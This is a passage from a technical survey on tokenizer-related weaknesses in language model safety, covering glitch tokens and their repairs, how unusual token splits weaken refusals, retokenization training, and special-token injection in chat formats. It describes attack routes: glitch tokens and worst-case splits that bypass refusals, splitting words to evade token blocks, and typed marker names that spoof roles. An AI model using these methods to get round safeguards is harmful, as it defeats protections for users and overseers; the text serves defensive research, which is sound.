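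The October test also has no control group of the same requests without a glitch token. Models answer some harmful requests anyway, so glitch tokens may not cause the whole 23.4 percent. The repair provides better evidence because it leaves the text unchanged and alters only how the tokenizer splits one string, so the drop of 17.3 percentage points must come from the split. The repair works for about 87 percent of the glitch tokens in these three models. If the other 13 percent still led to unsafe answers at the old rate, they would account for about 3 of the remaining 6.1 points, and the rate for repaired tokens would be about 3.4 percent. A control group might have given a similar rate.

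The August finding that the attacks also worked on models with other tokenizers is hard to reconcile with this. Those tokenizers usually split a string that is one under-trained token in the first model into several ordinary tokens. If the string still weakens refusals in those models, under-training can't be the whole cause, and the oddness of the text probably contributes.

### Are these tokens too rare to matter?

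Glitch tokens also cause plenty of ordinary mistakes. One example is "fortawesome". When the user wrote "fort awesome" with a space, the model correctly described a library of icons, but for "fortawesome" it described a game about building forts. To measure such failures, Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random for each of five models and set three practical tasks:

- answer a question about something whose name contains the token
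- copy a sentence that contains it
- complete a piece of code that uses it as a name

The model failed at least one task for 70.7 percent of the tokens. This figure also lacks a comparison with normal tokens, and some of the tasks would be hard anyway because they involve obscure products that few people write about. But average accuracy rose from 45.2 to 67.8 percent after the repair, so the tokens caused many of the failures.

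A glitch token also impairs a model's predictions of the text that follows it. The researchers measured ten models' prediction loss on the 32 tokens after a glitch token, using the same text before and after the repair. The loss fell by 3.8 percent on average.

Users may rarely type glitch tokens, which appeared in only 1.9 percent of the questions in four standard benchmarks. Most questions that contain a glitch token don't depend on it. Across ten models and 31,640 answers, the repair changed the input in 489 cases but the result in only seven, of which five improved and two got worse.

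*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced GlitchHunter, found a much higher frequency, with glitch tokens making up more than 2 percent of all tokens in three real-world datasets. At that rate, a 100-token question would have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one. The two results differ by a factor of roughly a hundred, probably because the older models failed on many common tokens that newer models can handle.

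The skeptic is right about average performance in current models, but glitch tokens are much more common in some kinds of text than in others. They appeared in 7.6 percent of the programming problems and only 0.6 percent of the math problems. If a company's product name is a glitch token, it will appear constantly in the input to the company's customer service model. Rarity also doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose to type glitch tokens.

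### Repairs inside the model

The most obvious repair is to train the finished model on the tokens it missed. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tried this on Llama-2-7B-chat with 3,000 examples of repeating a string. The model's score on a programming test fell from 12.9 to 0.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3 to 22.9 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) fine-tuned the same model and reported a much smaller drop on MMLU, from 46.4 to 42.3 percent. The damage seems to depend on how the model is trained, but training on a narrow set of exercises can make it worse at unrelated tasks.

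GlitchProber leaves the weights alone and corrects the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model reads a text. Zhang and colleagues found that glitch tokens produce abnormal activations in Llama-2, above all in layers 19 to 31 of its 32 layers. They then looked at the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The correction works as follows:

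1. Run a sample of normal tokens through the model and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. Note the neurons that are active for more than 99 percent of these tokens, and those that are active for none.
3. When a glitch token comes up, add a fixed amount to the first group and divide the second group by a fixed factor.

In Llama-2 they do this only in layers 19 to 28, because changes very close to the output made the repair less effective. Judged by whether the model could repeat the token, the method repaired an average of 50.06 percent of glitch tokens across five models. It also weakened the model's other abilities somewhat, and Llama-2's MMLU score fell from 45.3 to 41.7 percent. Fan and colleagues found little change in most models, but Yi-6B's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 40.7 to 11.2 percent. Their simple version of GlitchProber also ran at less than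 a fifth of the original model's speed.

GlitchEdit mixes the token's embedding with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens. It tries different proportions and keeps a mixture only if the model's behavior improves. The edit requires no training and doesn't slow the model down, but it can't add what the model never learned about the token. For example, mixing in the embeddings of other usernames might make the model treat " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a username, but it wouldn't add its spelling. In models with tied embeddings, the edit also affects how the model writes the token.

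GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component, called an adapter, to the MLP blocks. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W′ = W + λ · (α/r) · AB

where A and B are two narrow matrices that training adjusts, r is their inner width, and α sets the strength of the correction. Fan and colleagues set both r and α to 4. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the original model handles all other prompts. In Llama-2 the adapter has about 1.2 million parameters, compared with 6.74 billion in the model.

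Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88 percent. But they trained the adapter on the same tokens and repetition prompt they used for testing, so part of this success may be memorization. Tang and colleagues measured 70.73 percent with other prompts and newer models. They compared all four methods on ten models and counted a token as repaired only if the model could then repeat it, spell it and count its characters.

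| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Unsafe answers (three models) | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | – | 23.4% | – |
| GlitchProber | activations | 24.63% | 382 | 21.2% | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 8.8% | none |
| GlitchCleaner | adapter in the MLP blocks | 70.73% | 713 | 15.6% | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | token numbers in the input | 85.10% | 0 | 6.1% | under 0.1% |

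The team that ran this comparison also developed GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch, so an independent test would be useful. The ranking does not depend on the broad definition of a glitch token, however. If the term covers only tokens the model fails to repeat, the four repair rates are 22.9, 56.1, 68.3 and 82.2 percent.

GlitchCleaner repairs more tokens than GlitchEdit but leaves almost twice as many unsafe answers. Teaching a model to repeat a token therefore doesn't necessarily restore its ability to refuse. GlitchCleaner may leave more unsafe answers because its adapter learns from examples in which the model does what the user asks and, once the gate opens, acts on the whole prompt, including the harmful request. GlitchEdit only makes one embedding look more normal, which may be enough for the rest of the model to detect that the request is harmful. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

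### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

All three repairs need access to the model's internals. A provider that has already tested and deployed a model may prefer to change only the tokenizer. The simplest idea is to delete the merge rule that creates a bad token, so that the text stays in smaller, better-trained pieces.

Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. They deleted the final merge rule of every glitch token, tokenized all vocabulary entries again, and repeated their tests. In Llama, 36.82 percent of the glitch tokens became normal, but 9.73 percent of the normal tokens became glitch tokens. Since Llama has far more normal tokens, the second group was larger:

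- Before the change, 22,026 tokens were glitch tokens and 106,230 were normal.
- The deletion repaired about 8,110 glitch tokens.
- It broke about 10,340 normal tokens.
- That left about 24,250 glitch tokens, which raised their share of the vocabulary from 17.17 to 18.91 percent.

In Qwen, the share rose from 11.86 to 12.74 percent.

In Qwen, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer needs it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the merge rule for "rastructure", the fragment never forms, so the later rule that joins it to the rest of the word cannot apply. "Infrastructure" remains in the vocabulary with a well-trained embedding, but the tokenizer can no longer produce it. The model receives the word as three tokens, a split it has rarely seen, and fails the test.

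The token that a merge rule produces can therefore be both an input to the model and a component of longer tokens. Deleting the rule removes both uses, which does the most damage when the token is merge residue.

Deleting rules further back in the merge history didn't consistently repair more glitch tokens, and each further step broke more normal ones. Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules behind each glitch token's two parts, and then the rules behind the parts of those parts. The share of repaired tokens went from 36.82 to 33.14 and then 37.84 percent in Llama, and from 40.73 to 44.23 and then 38.61 percent in Qwen, so no single depth was best for both models.

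*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* describes leaf pruning, a safer way to delete tokens. It removes only "leaf" tokens, which are not used to build any other token. When a leaf is removed, the tokens it was built from may become leaves and can be removed next. In the small vocabulary with "the", "then" and "xqz", this method could remove the spam token "xqz" and then its fragment "xq". Leaf pruning is thus suitable for unwanted spam phrases at the end of a merge chain, but it can't remove a residue such as "rastructure" while keeping "Infrastructure", the useful word built from it.

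### Removing residue after the merging

*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes merge residue from trained models with little harm and no further training. It differs from merge deletion mainly in the order of the steps. LiteToken first runs the original tokenizer to the end with all its rules, so "infrastructure" forms as usual and goes to the model as one token. It then splits only the residue tokens left in the final result, for example because of a typing error, and rejoins their pieces where the remaining vocabulary allows it.

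Joining the pieces a second time can also improve the neighboring tokens. The Qwen tokenizer splits one occurrence of "corruptions" into "cor" and "ruptions". LiteToken breaks up "ruptions" and produces "corruption" and "s" instead. Similarly, "democr" and "atically" become "democratic" and "ally". To prevent the model from writing the removed tokens, LiteToken also deletes their entries from the output matrix.

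To find residue, Sun and colleagues calculate for each token

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is how often it appears in the finished tokenization of a large corpus, and F₂ is how often it disappears into longer tokens. If a fragment such as "includ" appears 20 times alone and 980 times inside longer tokens, R is 0.02. A low R isn't sufficient, because it would also catch useful pieces such as "re" and "import". These can stand next to many different tokens, while "includ" is nearly always followed by one of a few endings. The program therefore removes a token only if its neighbors on at least one side are also fairly predictable, as measured by entropy. In Qwen's vocabulary, 4,784 of 94,376 tokens made of basic English characters met both conditions, or 5.07 percent. In Gemma 3, the share was 10.36 percent.

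With LiteToken, nearly all scores across five models and six benchmarks fell slightly, and a couple stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B's score, for example, fell from 68.39 to 68.12 percent on MMLU and from 84.53 to 84.38 percent on GSM8K. The only reported increase, from 39.38 to 72.98 percent, almost certainly comes from a misprint in the lower figure. Sentences that contained residue became about 1.5 to 4.5 percent longer in tokens.

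Sun and colleagues also tested 10,000 questions with small disturbances that force a residue token to appear. For instance, "asssembly" with an extra "s" becomes "ass" and "sembly". On a 100-point scale that measures overlap with the correct answer, the disturbances lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and 0.82 points with LiteToken. Almost half of the difference between these drops comes from LiteToken's lower score on the undisturbed questions. On the disturbed questions, LiteToken raised the score only from 79.66 to 80.16 for Qwen3-8B and from 83.12 to 83.30 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

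Several differences could explain why LiteToken did so much better than merge deletion. It removes fewer tokens, and it chooses them by how they occur in text rather than by whether the model fails on them. The tests also differ. Tang and colleagues test every vocabulary entry once, so a broken rare token counts as much as a broken common one, while a benchmark average could stay high even with thousands of broken rare tokens.

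The order of the steps is still the most important reason, and Tang and colleagues isolated it in an experiment. They split each glitch token into the same two parts as before, but only after the tokenizer had finished. This repaired 38.38 percent of the glitch tokens in Llama and 41.86 percent in Qwen, slightly more than deleting the rules had. It broke no normal tokens, so all the damage to words like "Infrastructure" had come from interrupting the merges.

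LiteToken's good results don't mean that residue was a serious problem. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 17 and 81 percent of the test questions contained at least one residue token, yet the models did slightly better with those tokens than without them. Many residues evidently occur often enough in training for a model to learn them. Shao cites earlier machine translation experiments in which splitting rare tokens into parts brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made the results much worse.

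### Choosing a split for each token

Like LiteToken, GlitchPatch runs after the tokenizer. It looks up each token ID in a table and replaces known glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text. Frozen models can often process text split in such unusual ways, but some splits work much better than others, so GlitchPatch searches for a good one for each glitch token.

The search treats the positions between a token's bytes as points on a line, and each normal token that matches a stretch of those bytes as a step between two points. Any chain of steps from the beginning to the end is a possible replacement. For "rastructure", the chain could be "ra" and "structure" if both are normal tokens, even if the tokenizer didn't build "rastructure" from those two parts. When Tang and colleagues allowed only parts from the token's own merge history, the share of repaired tokens in Qwen3.8-27B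 fell from 87.50 to 73.82 percent.

A long token can have a great many possible replacements. The program therefore ranks them by how reliably the model handles each part and each pair of neighboring parts, and tests the best eight in full. Each candidate p for a glitch token g receives the score

U(g, p) = N_fix/m − κ · N_reg/m₊ − λ · Δ/B

There are m = 12 test prompts, and m₊ is the number that the model passed with the original token. N_fix is the number of previously failed prompts that the model now passes, and N_reg is the number of previously passed prompts that it now fails. Δ is the number of additional tokens, up to a maximum of B = 8. The constants κ = 2 and λ = 0.02 penalise new errors heavily and extra length lightly.

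Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. One candidate fixes 7 of the 8 failures, breaks one success and adds two tokens. Its score is 7/12 − 2 · 1/4 − 0.02 · 2/8, or about 0.08. Another candidate fixes only 5 failures but breaks nothing and adds three tokens, so it scores about 0.41. The program selects the second candidate because breaking a success lowers the score more than fixing a failure raises it.

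The winning candidate must score above 0.05, pass three separate check prompts, and pass four more prompts in a final calibration. If it fails the calibration, the program keeps the original token and does not try the runner-up, because if it tested one candidate after another, one would eventually pass by chance.

This procedure repaired 85.10 percent of glitch tokens on average, ranging from 80.50 percent in Gemma 4 E4B to 91.04 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. The average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. Breaking each token into single characters or bytes, even without a limit on length, repaired only about half of the glitch tokens in the three models where the researchers tried it.

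No normal token became a glitch token in any of the ten models, which follows from the design. The table contains only glitch tokens, so a text without any of them passes through unchanged:

R(T(x)) = T(x)

where T(x) is the tokenizer's output for text x and R is the replacement step. The model then receives exactly the same numbers as before and gives every possible answer the same probability. The full test of the vocabulary could not have found a broken normal token unless the software had a bug.

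The guarantee doesn't cover texts in which a token is replaced, because the model then reads a different sequence and its answer about another part of the text could change. Tang and colleagues checked this with 1,500 questions about the normal words next to a repaired token, 500 for each of three models. Six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, so any harm to answers about the surrounding text seems very small. The count of broken tokens also leaves out glitch tokens that get worse. For example, a token that the model could repeat but not spell before the replacement, and could spell but not repeat afterwards, would count as a glitch token both times. The penalty for new errors makes such replacements less likely but doesn't rule them out.

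### What stays unrepaired

GlitchPatch repaired 25,770 of the 29,451 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Of the 3,681 left, 1,473 (5 percent of all the model's glitch tokens) are single bytes and other short pieces that no combination of normal tokens can replace. Only a change inside the model could help with these.

The other 2,208 have at least one alternative, but none solved the problem. For most, the best alternative brought too little improvement to pass the threshold. Some received a replacement and still failed the final test. The chance of success rises with the number of alternatives, from 85.4 percent for tokens with one to three to 98.7 percent for those with more than fifty.

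The unsafe rate of 6.1 percent understates the risk from the remaining tokens, because it applies to tokens drawn at random, most of which have a repair. An attacker who knows which tokens the table doesn't cover could use only those. The table also can't help with glitch tokens that the original tests missed. And because GlitchPatch changes only the input, it can't help when the model writes a glitch token in its own answer.

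Finally, each table is valid for only one tokenizer and one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights). Fine-tuning can change which tokens the model fails on and which splits it reads well, so developers must repeat the search for every new version. On eight A100 graphics processors, the search took from 22 minutes for Mistral-7B to about two hours for Llama-3.1-70B. That is very little time compared with training a model, but a provider with hundreds of fine-tuned versions would need hundreds of tables.

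## Why safety training covers only one way of splitting a text

Repairs such as GlitchPatch work because a model can often read a split that wasn't in its training data. But reading the text correctly doesn't guarantee that the model will respond as it would to the usual split. Developers run their safety examples through the ordinary tokenizer, so each example trains the model on only one split of its text.

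### Counting the splits

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate the choice of splits with a tiny vocabulary. It contains the 26 letters and the tokens "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenization of "revolution" is the single token, but the vocabulary allows others. Let N(j) be the number of ways to spell the first j letters, with N(0) = 1. Then

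N(j) = Σ N(i)

where the sum runs over every earlier position i from which a single token reaches position j. There is one way to spell "r", two ways to spell "re" and four ways to spell "revol". The count stays at four until the last letter, where three different tokens can end: "n" (four ways), "ution" (four ways) and "revolution" (one way). The total is nine.

The number of splits multiplies with each word, so ten words like this one would have 9¹⁰ splits, or about 3.5 billion. Real vocabularies contain many more pieces. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 splits of the word "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary and more than 10²⁶⁷ splits of the paper's own abstract.

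The number of possible splits also depends on how well a vocabulary covers the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that a typical Bengali sentence has about 10⁶⁴ splits under Gemma 3's vocabulary but only a few thousand under Qwen3's. Qwen3's tokenizer breaks Bengali almost into single characters, which leaves few other ways to split it. Many Armenian sentences have only one possible split under Qwen3.

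### What training leaves open

Suppose a safety example contains the word "revolution", which the tokenizer encodes as a single token. Training adjusts the weights so that this token, in this context, leads to the intended answer. The calculation doesn't include the other eight token sequences that spell the word. None of them contains the token "revolution", so the model's response to them depends on what it learned elsewhere about "re", "ol", "ution" and the single letters.

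GPT-2's tokenizer encodes " dictionary" as one token but " dictionaries" as " diction" and "aries", so a model has to learn something about spelling to connect the two. Pretraining gives it many chances to do so. Safety training uses much less data, and its effects carry over less reliably to unusual splits, which can weaken a model's refusals even though the text is unchanged.

The vocabulary therefore determines in advance which splits safety training will cover. Its tokens determine which splits are possible, and its merge order selects the canonical split, which is the one the model will see. Training on the model's own answers, as in reinforcement learning, adds little variety, because models rarely write in other splits. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the total probability a model gives to a text across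 all its splits. In most cases, counting only the canonical split changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 percent. Models do sometimes favor another split. For example, Gemma's tokenizer cuts " tongueless" into three pieces that break up the word "tongue", but Geh and colleagues found that the model slightly preferred " tongue" and "less", with a probability of 52 percent against 47.

Typed text always gets the canonical split. But if a developer prunes the vocabulary, replaces the tokenizer or substitutes other tokens for glitch tokens, ordinary text reaches the model in splits that its safety training never included.

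### How well models read unusual splits

Models cope surprisingly well with unusual splits. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models the questions from 20 benchmarks, first in random noncanonical splits and then character by character. The table shows the average share of normal performance each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
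|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages combine very different results. On a set of difficult science questions, random splits lowered OLMo's score from 77.0 to 39.6 percent but lowered Qwen's by only 1.8 points.

Although the canonical split is the most familiar to the model, some tasks became easier with a different one. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, Llama's score on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Splitting program code into characters raised its score on describing the code from 68.6 to 82.9 percent.

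Models learn to answer sensibly mainly through instruction tuning. A base model given a prompt split into single characters wrote garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated 90.8 percent of unusually split words, about as many as the instruction-tuned version (92.0 percent). Neither version could reliably tell such a word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both understand the words but treat them as misspelled text. The base model continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned to write a fluent reply in a separate turn.

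*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) compared OLMo-2-7B's internal states for different splits of the same prompt throughout pretraining. The states moved closer together in most layers as training went on, but some distance remained, and in the final layer the average distance grew.

### Large differences between languages

The results of Zheng and colleagues come almost entirely from English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks, including math problems, reading comprehension and general knowledge. Random splits lowered the average score by 23.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting the text into single characters lowered it by 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 percent, respectively. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, random splits lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by only 12.3 percent,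 but the two studies used different sets of tasks.

Unusual splits usually contain more tokens, so the longer input might cause the loss. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one multiple-choice science test with splits at most 5 percent longer than the canonical one.

| Language | Canonical split | Unusual split of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
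| German | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |

The conclusion that length alone cannot explain the loss is convincing for Hungarian and Arabic, but in English and Chinese almost no loss is left to explain. Splits of similar length may also differ less from the canonical one, so the test does not fully separate the two causes.

Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokenizer breaks into more pieces. A vocabulary built mostly from English text may therefore leave speakers of other languages with a model that depends more on exactly how a text is split. Larger models did somewhat better. The loss on math problems was 21.1 percent for Qwen3-4B and 16.2 percent for Qwen3-14B. None of the models in either study has more than 14 billion parameters, so the losses may be smaller in today's leading models.

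### Measuring the gap between meaning and behavior

Both studies measured correct answers, not refusals. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, examined how far a model's behavior can change while the text, and therefore its meaning, stays the same. They first measured how well the model predicts a fixed continuation y after a text in split t:

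f(t) = −log P(y | t)

A higher value of f means the model gives the continuation a lower probability. The experiment used twenty sentences, split one token at a time into two, and measured the change in f for the base version of OLMo-2-7B. Across 526 such splits, the median change was +0.11, which makes the continuation about 10 percent less likely. In 39 percent of cases, the split made the continuation more likely. The largest change, +4.02, came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a canyon, and made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

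It is hard to predict which splits will matter. Wolf and colleagues tested seven properties of each split, such as the token's length and frequency, and found that they explained little of the variation. They then applied up to twenty successive splits to each of sixteen sentences. The model's predictions got worse in every sentence, but at very different rates. In nine sentences each further split did more damage than the last, and in four it did less. A developer therefore can't test a handful of splits and assume the rest will behave similarly.

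In a second measurement, the researchers trained two simple classifiers on the instruction-tuned model's internal state at the end of a prompt, using only canonical splits. One separates harmful from harmless requests, and the other assigns harmful requests to one of six topics. The researchers then applied both classifiers to 63 new harmful requests.

| Split of the request | Recognized as harmful | Topic identified |
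|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Selected worst cases | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35 percent of the time. In the worst cases, the model's internal state still reveals the topic about as well as with random splits, but the signal that normally leads to a refusal is mostly gone. When the researchers artificially added this signal back, the model refused 79 percent of the requests it had previously answered. So the model could still refuse, but the unusual split had failed to trigger the refusal. Adding the signal is not a practical defense, because in an earlier run it also made the model refuse 55 percent of harmless requests.

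### Varying the prompt but not the answer

The obvious remedy, which predates today's chat models, is to train on several splits of each text. In *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) applied it to machine translation. At every step of splitting a text, their program skips each possible merge with probability p, but only during training. Setting p = 0 gives the canonical split, and p = 1 gives single characters. At p = 0.1, the value they used for most languages, "unrelated" may be split into "un", "rel" and "ated" one time and "un", "relat" and "ed" the next.

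Varying how text was split during training improved translations by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation. The benefit shrank as the training data grew. With 16 million sentence pairs, varying the splits only in the source text raised the score from 34.37 to 34.82, while varying them in the translation as well lowered it to 33.66. Provilkov and colleagues guessed that it matters more for a model to understand its input than to see different ways of producing the same output.

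Wolf and colleagues prove a result that points the same way. Suppose the next word is certainly "revolution", but the training data spell it in one of its nine splits at random. Even a perfect model can't know which split is coming, so its average loss is at least log 9, or about 2.2. In general, if q is the distribution from which the splits of the answer are drawn and P is the model's own,

token loss = text loss + H(q) + KL(q ‖ P)

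H(q) is the entropy of the random choice of split, and the last term measures how much the model's distribution over splits differs from q. Training can reduce the last term to zero but cannot change H(q). H(q) is zero when answers keep their canonical split, so randomly re-splitting them raises the minimum loss.

Re-splitting the prompt does not change the lowest possible loss, which is still the uncertainty about the answer given the prompt's text. The program picks the split by looking only at that text, so the choice contains no information about the answer. Researchers call this a label-preserving augmentation because it changes the training example but not the correct response, much as a rotated photo of a cat still shows a cat.

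After both prompts and answers were heavily re-split, between 42 and 92 percent of the tokens in a model's output were noncanonical, compared with under 0.1 percent after only the prompts were re-split.

### How far training closes the gap

To cover more splits, Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B to imitate a frozen copy of itself. The copy receives the canonical split of each prompt, and the model in training receives eight random splits. Training penalizes any difference between their predictions, so the developer doesn't have to write any refusals. The 5,600 prompts included 1,547 harmful ones, drawn from a pool of 320.

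The researchers then tested 200 other harmful requests, choosing difficult splits separately for each trained model. They also counted how often the models refused 250 safe requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Unsafe answers on unusual splits | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Self-imitation, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Light re-splitting of prompts and answers | 20.5% | 10.8% |
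| Ordinary fine-tuning on re-split prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Self-imitation on re-split prompts | 2.0% | 6.8% |

The absolute figures are probably too high, because in a small sample a human agreed with only about 70 percent of the automatic judge's "unsafe" labels. Rates from a second judge were lower throughout but still showed a large improvement.

The gain required very fine random splits, with 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical split, and training that included harmful requests. With only 1.28 times as many tokens, the unsafe rate was still 16.5 percent. Without harmful requests in the training, the rate fell only to 31.5 percent, although the model's internal states for different splits had moved much closer together. The model could learn that two splits mean the same thing and still refuse a request in only one of them.

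Adding more splits of each prompt also did not make up for having fewer prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, cutting the number of prompts to an eighth raised the unsafe rate from 2.2 to 6.0 percent. When the researchers replaced the missing prompts with more splits of the remaining ones, the rate rose to 20.6 percent. They trained only one model per condition, so the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain.

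The training lowered OLMo's scores on tests of knowledge, math and following instructions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B's scores fell by 9 to 10 points in knowledge and math and by 23 in following instructions, and its unsafe rate fell less than OLMo's, from 38.5 to 9.5 percent. The training also made both models more vulnerable to one kind of attack that changes the text itself. A variant that compares internal states instead of predictions avoided this problem, but it lowered Gemma's math score by 54 points.

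Other attempts suggest that results depend heavily on how the model is trained. Steger and colleagues found that random splits lowered a small Llama model's accuracy on word puzzles by 29.8 percent, and that fine-tuning on varied splits nearly eliminated the loss. Using varied splits only in pretraining helped mildly. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on up to 30 versions of each English question, which they call an effective remedy. Accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent, but accuracy on canonical splits rose just as much, from 78.3 to 81.8 percent. The relative gap stayed at about 8.6 percent, so the model got better at the task without becoming less dependent on the split.

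### Blocked tokens and mismatched filters

Blocking a token does not block the string it spells, because a string has many splits. If a developer sets the probability of the token "revolution" to zero to keep the model from writing the word, there are still eight other ways to split it. If the model originally gave 98 percent to "revolution", 1 percent to "re" and 1 percent to everything else, the software rescales the remaining probabilities and "re" rises to 50 percent. The model can then finish the word in pieces. Blocking "re" as well would interfere with thousands of harmless words. To keep a string out of the output, a developer has to convert the tokens back into text and search that text for the string, including partial matches that later tokens could complete.

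Many providers use a second, smaller model to filter the main model's inputs and outputs. If the two have different tokenizers, the filter splits the text in its own way. This can be an advantage, since an unusual split that the main model mishandles disappears when the filter converts the tokens back to text and tokenizes it again. But the filter also has its own under-trained tokens, so one built on o200k might misread a Chinese gambling phrase that a main model with cl100k handles well.

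The mismatch is most awkward for filters that judge individual tokens. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such filter. To label its training data, the developers had several models continue each answer from every token, and used a threshold of 85 percent unsafe continuations to find the point where the answer turns unsafe. These points lie at the token boundaries of one vocabulary. Another model's token may extend across such a boundary, so the filter can't always give a separate verdict for each of that model's tokens.

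A filter that uses the main model's probabilities has to translate between vocabularies too. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) identifies tokens that a reference model gives a higher probability after harmful requests than after harmless ones. To use them on a different model, it has to map each one to a token in that model's vocabulary and give it a weight. If "revolution" is one token in the first vocabulary and three in the second, no single probability in the second model corresponds exactly to the first model's probability for the word.

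## Special and reserved tokens as room for later safeguards

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of token numbers, and only a few special tokens separate the developer's instructions from the user's words or from a web page the model has just opened. The way these markers are split can therefore change who seems to be speaking, while an unusual split of ordinary text mostly affects how well the model reads it. Many vocabularies also contain reserved tokens, the one part that developers deliberately leave open. Developers can turn these into new markers later, so they might leave room for safeguards that nobody had thought of at the start.

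### A marker that users cannot type

Alpaca, an early set of training examples for following instructions, marked each instruction with the text "### Instruction:". A user who types this text produces the same tokens as the developer's software, so the model can only infer from context which of the two wrote it.

A special token avoids this problem if the software handles it properly. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that marks the assistant's turn with token 32001. The developer's software inserts that number directly. If a user types out the marker's name, the tokenizer can split it into six ordinary tokens (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958), so the model receives different input even though the text looks the same on a screen.

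Many tokenizers instead convert the typed name into the real marker. Willison passes on a warning from Andrej Karpathy, who compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. The widely used Transformers library has offered an option to split such names since August 2023, but developers have to switch it on. OpenAI's tiktoken library is stricter and by default stops with an error if a text contains the name of a special token, according to the copy of its code at GeneNetwork.

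Stopping when text contains a special token's name is safe but can interfere with legitimate work. In the forum thread *Disallowed special token found*, a programmer could not use a coding assistant on a project that teaches how language models work, because the project's files contained the name of a chat marker. Someone replied that this is a deliberate protection. Splitting the name into ordinary tokens would have kept the real marker out of the input and still let the assistant read the files.

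### OpenAI's harmony format

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use a chat format called harmony. If a user writes "Hi" and the model answers "Hello", the model's side of the exchange looks like this, with special tokens as numbers and ordinary tokens as words:

200006 · user · 200008 · Hi · 200007 · 200006 · assistant · 200005 · final · 200008 · Hello · 200002

A post in the forum thread *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?* lists the numbers of seven harmony markers.

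| Token | Use |
|---|---|
| 200006 | starts a message; the author's role follows |
| 200005 | introduces the name of a channel |
| 200008 | ends the header and starts the text |
| 200007 | ends a message |
| 200002 | ends the model's finished answer |
| 200012 | ends a call to a tool |
| 200003 | introduces the data format of a tool call |

OpenAI ranks the five roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked role. The three channels show whom a message is for. The "analysis" channel holds the model's reasoning, "commentary" holds tool calls, and "final" holds the answer for the user.

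The names of the roles and channels are ordinary words. The word "system" only counts as a role when it follows a start marker, so users can type it freely. Using ordinary words also means OpenAI could add a sixth role without adding a token, although the model would have to learn what the role means.

To make room for harmony, OpenAI added 1,090 special tokens after the ordinary ones in o200k, bringing the total to 201,088. The numbers of the ordinary tokens did not change. Most of the special tokens are placeholders without a function. Each needs a row of 2,880 numbers in both the input and the output matrix, so together they add about 6.3 million parameters, or 0.005 percent of the larger model's 116.8 billion.

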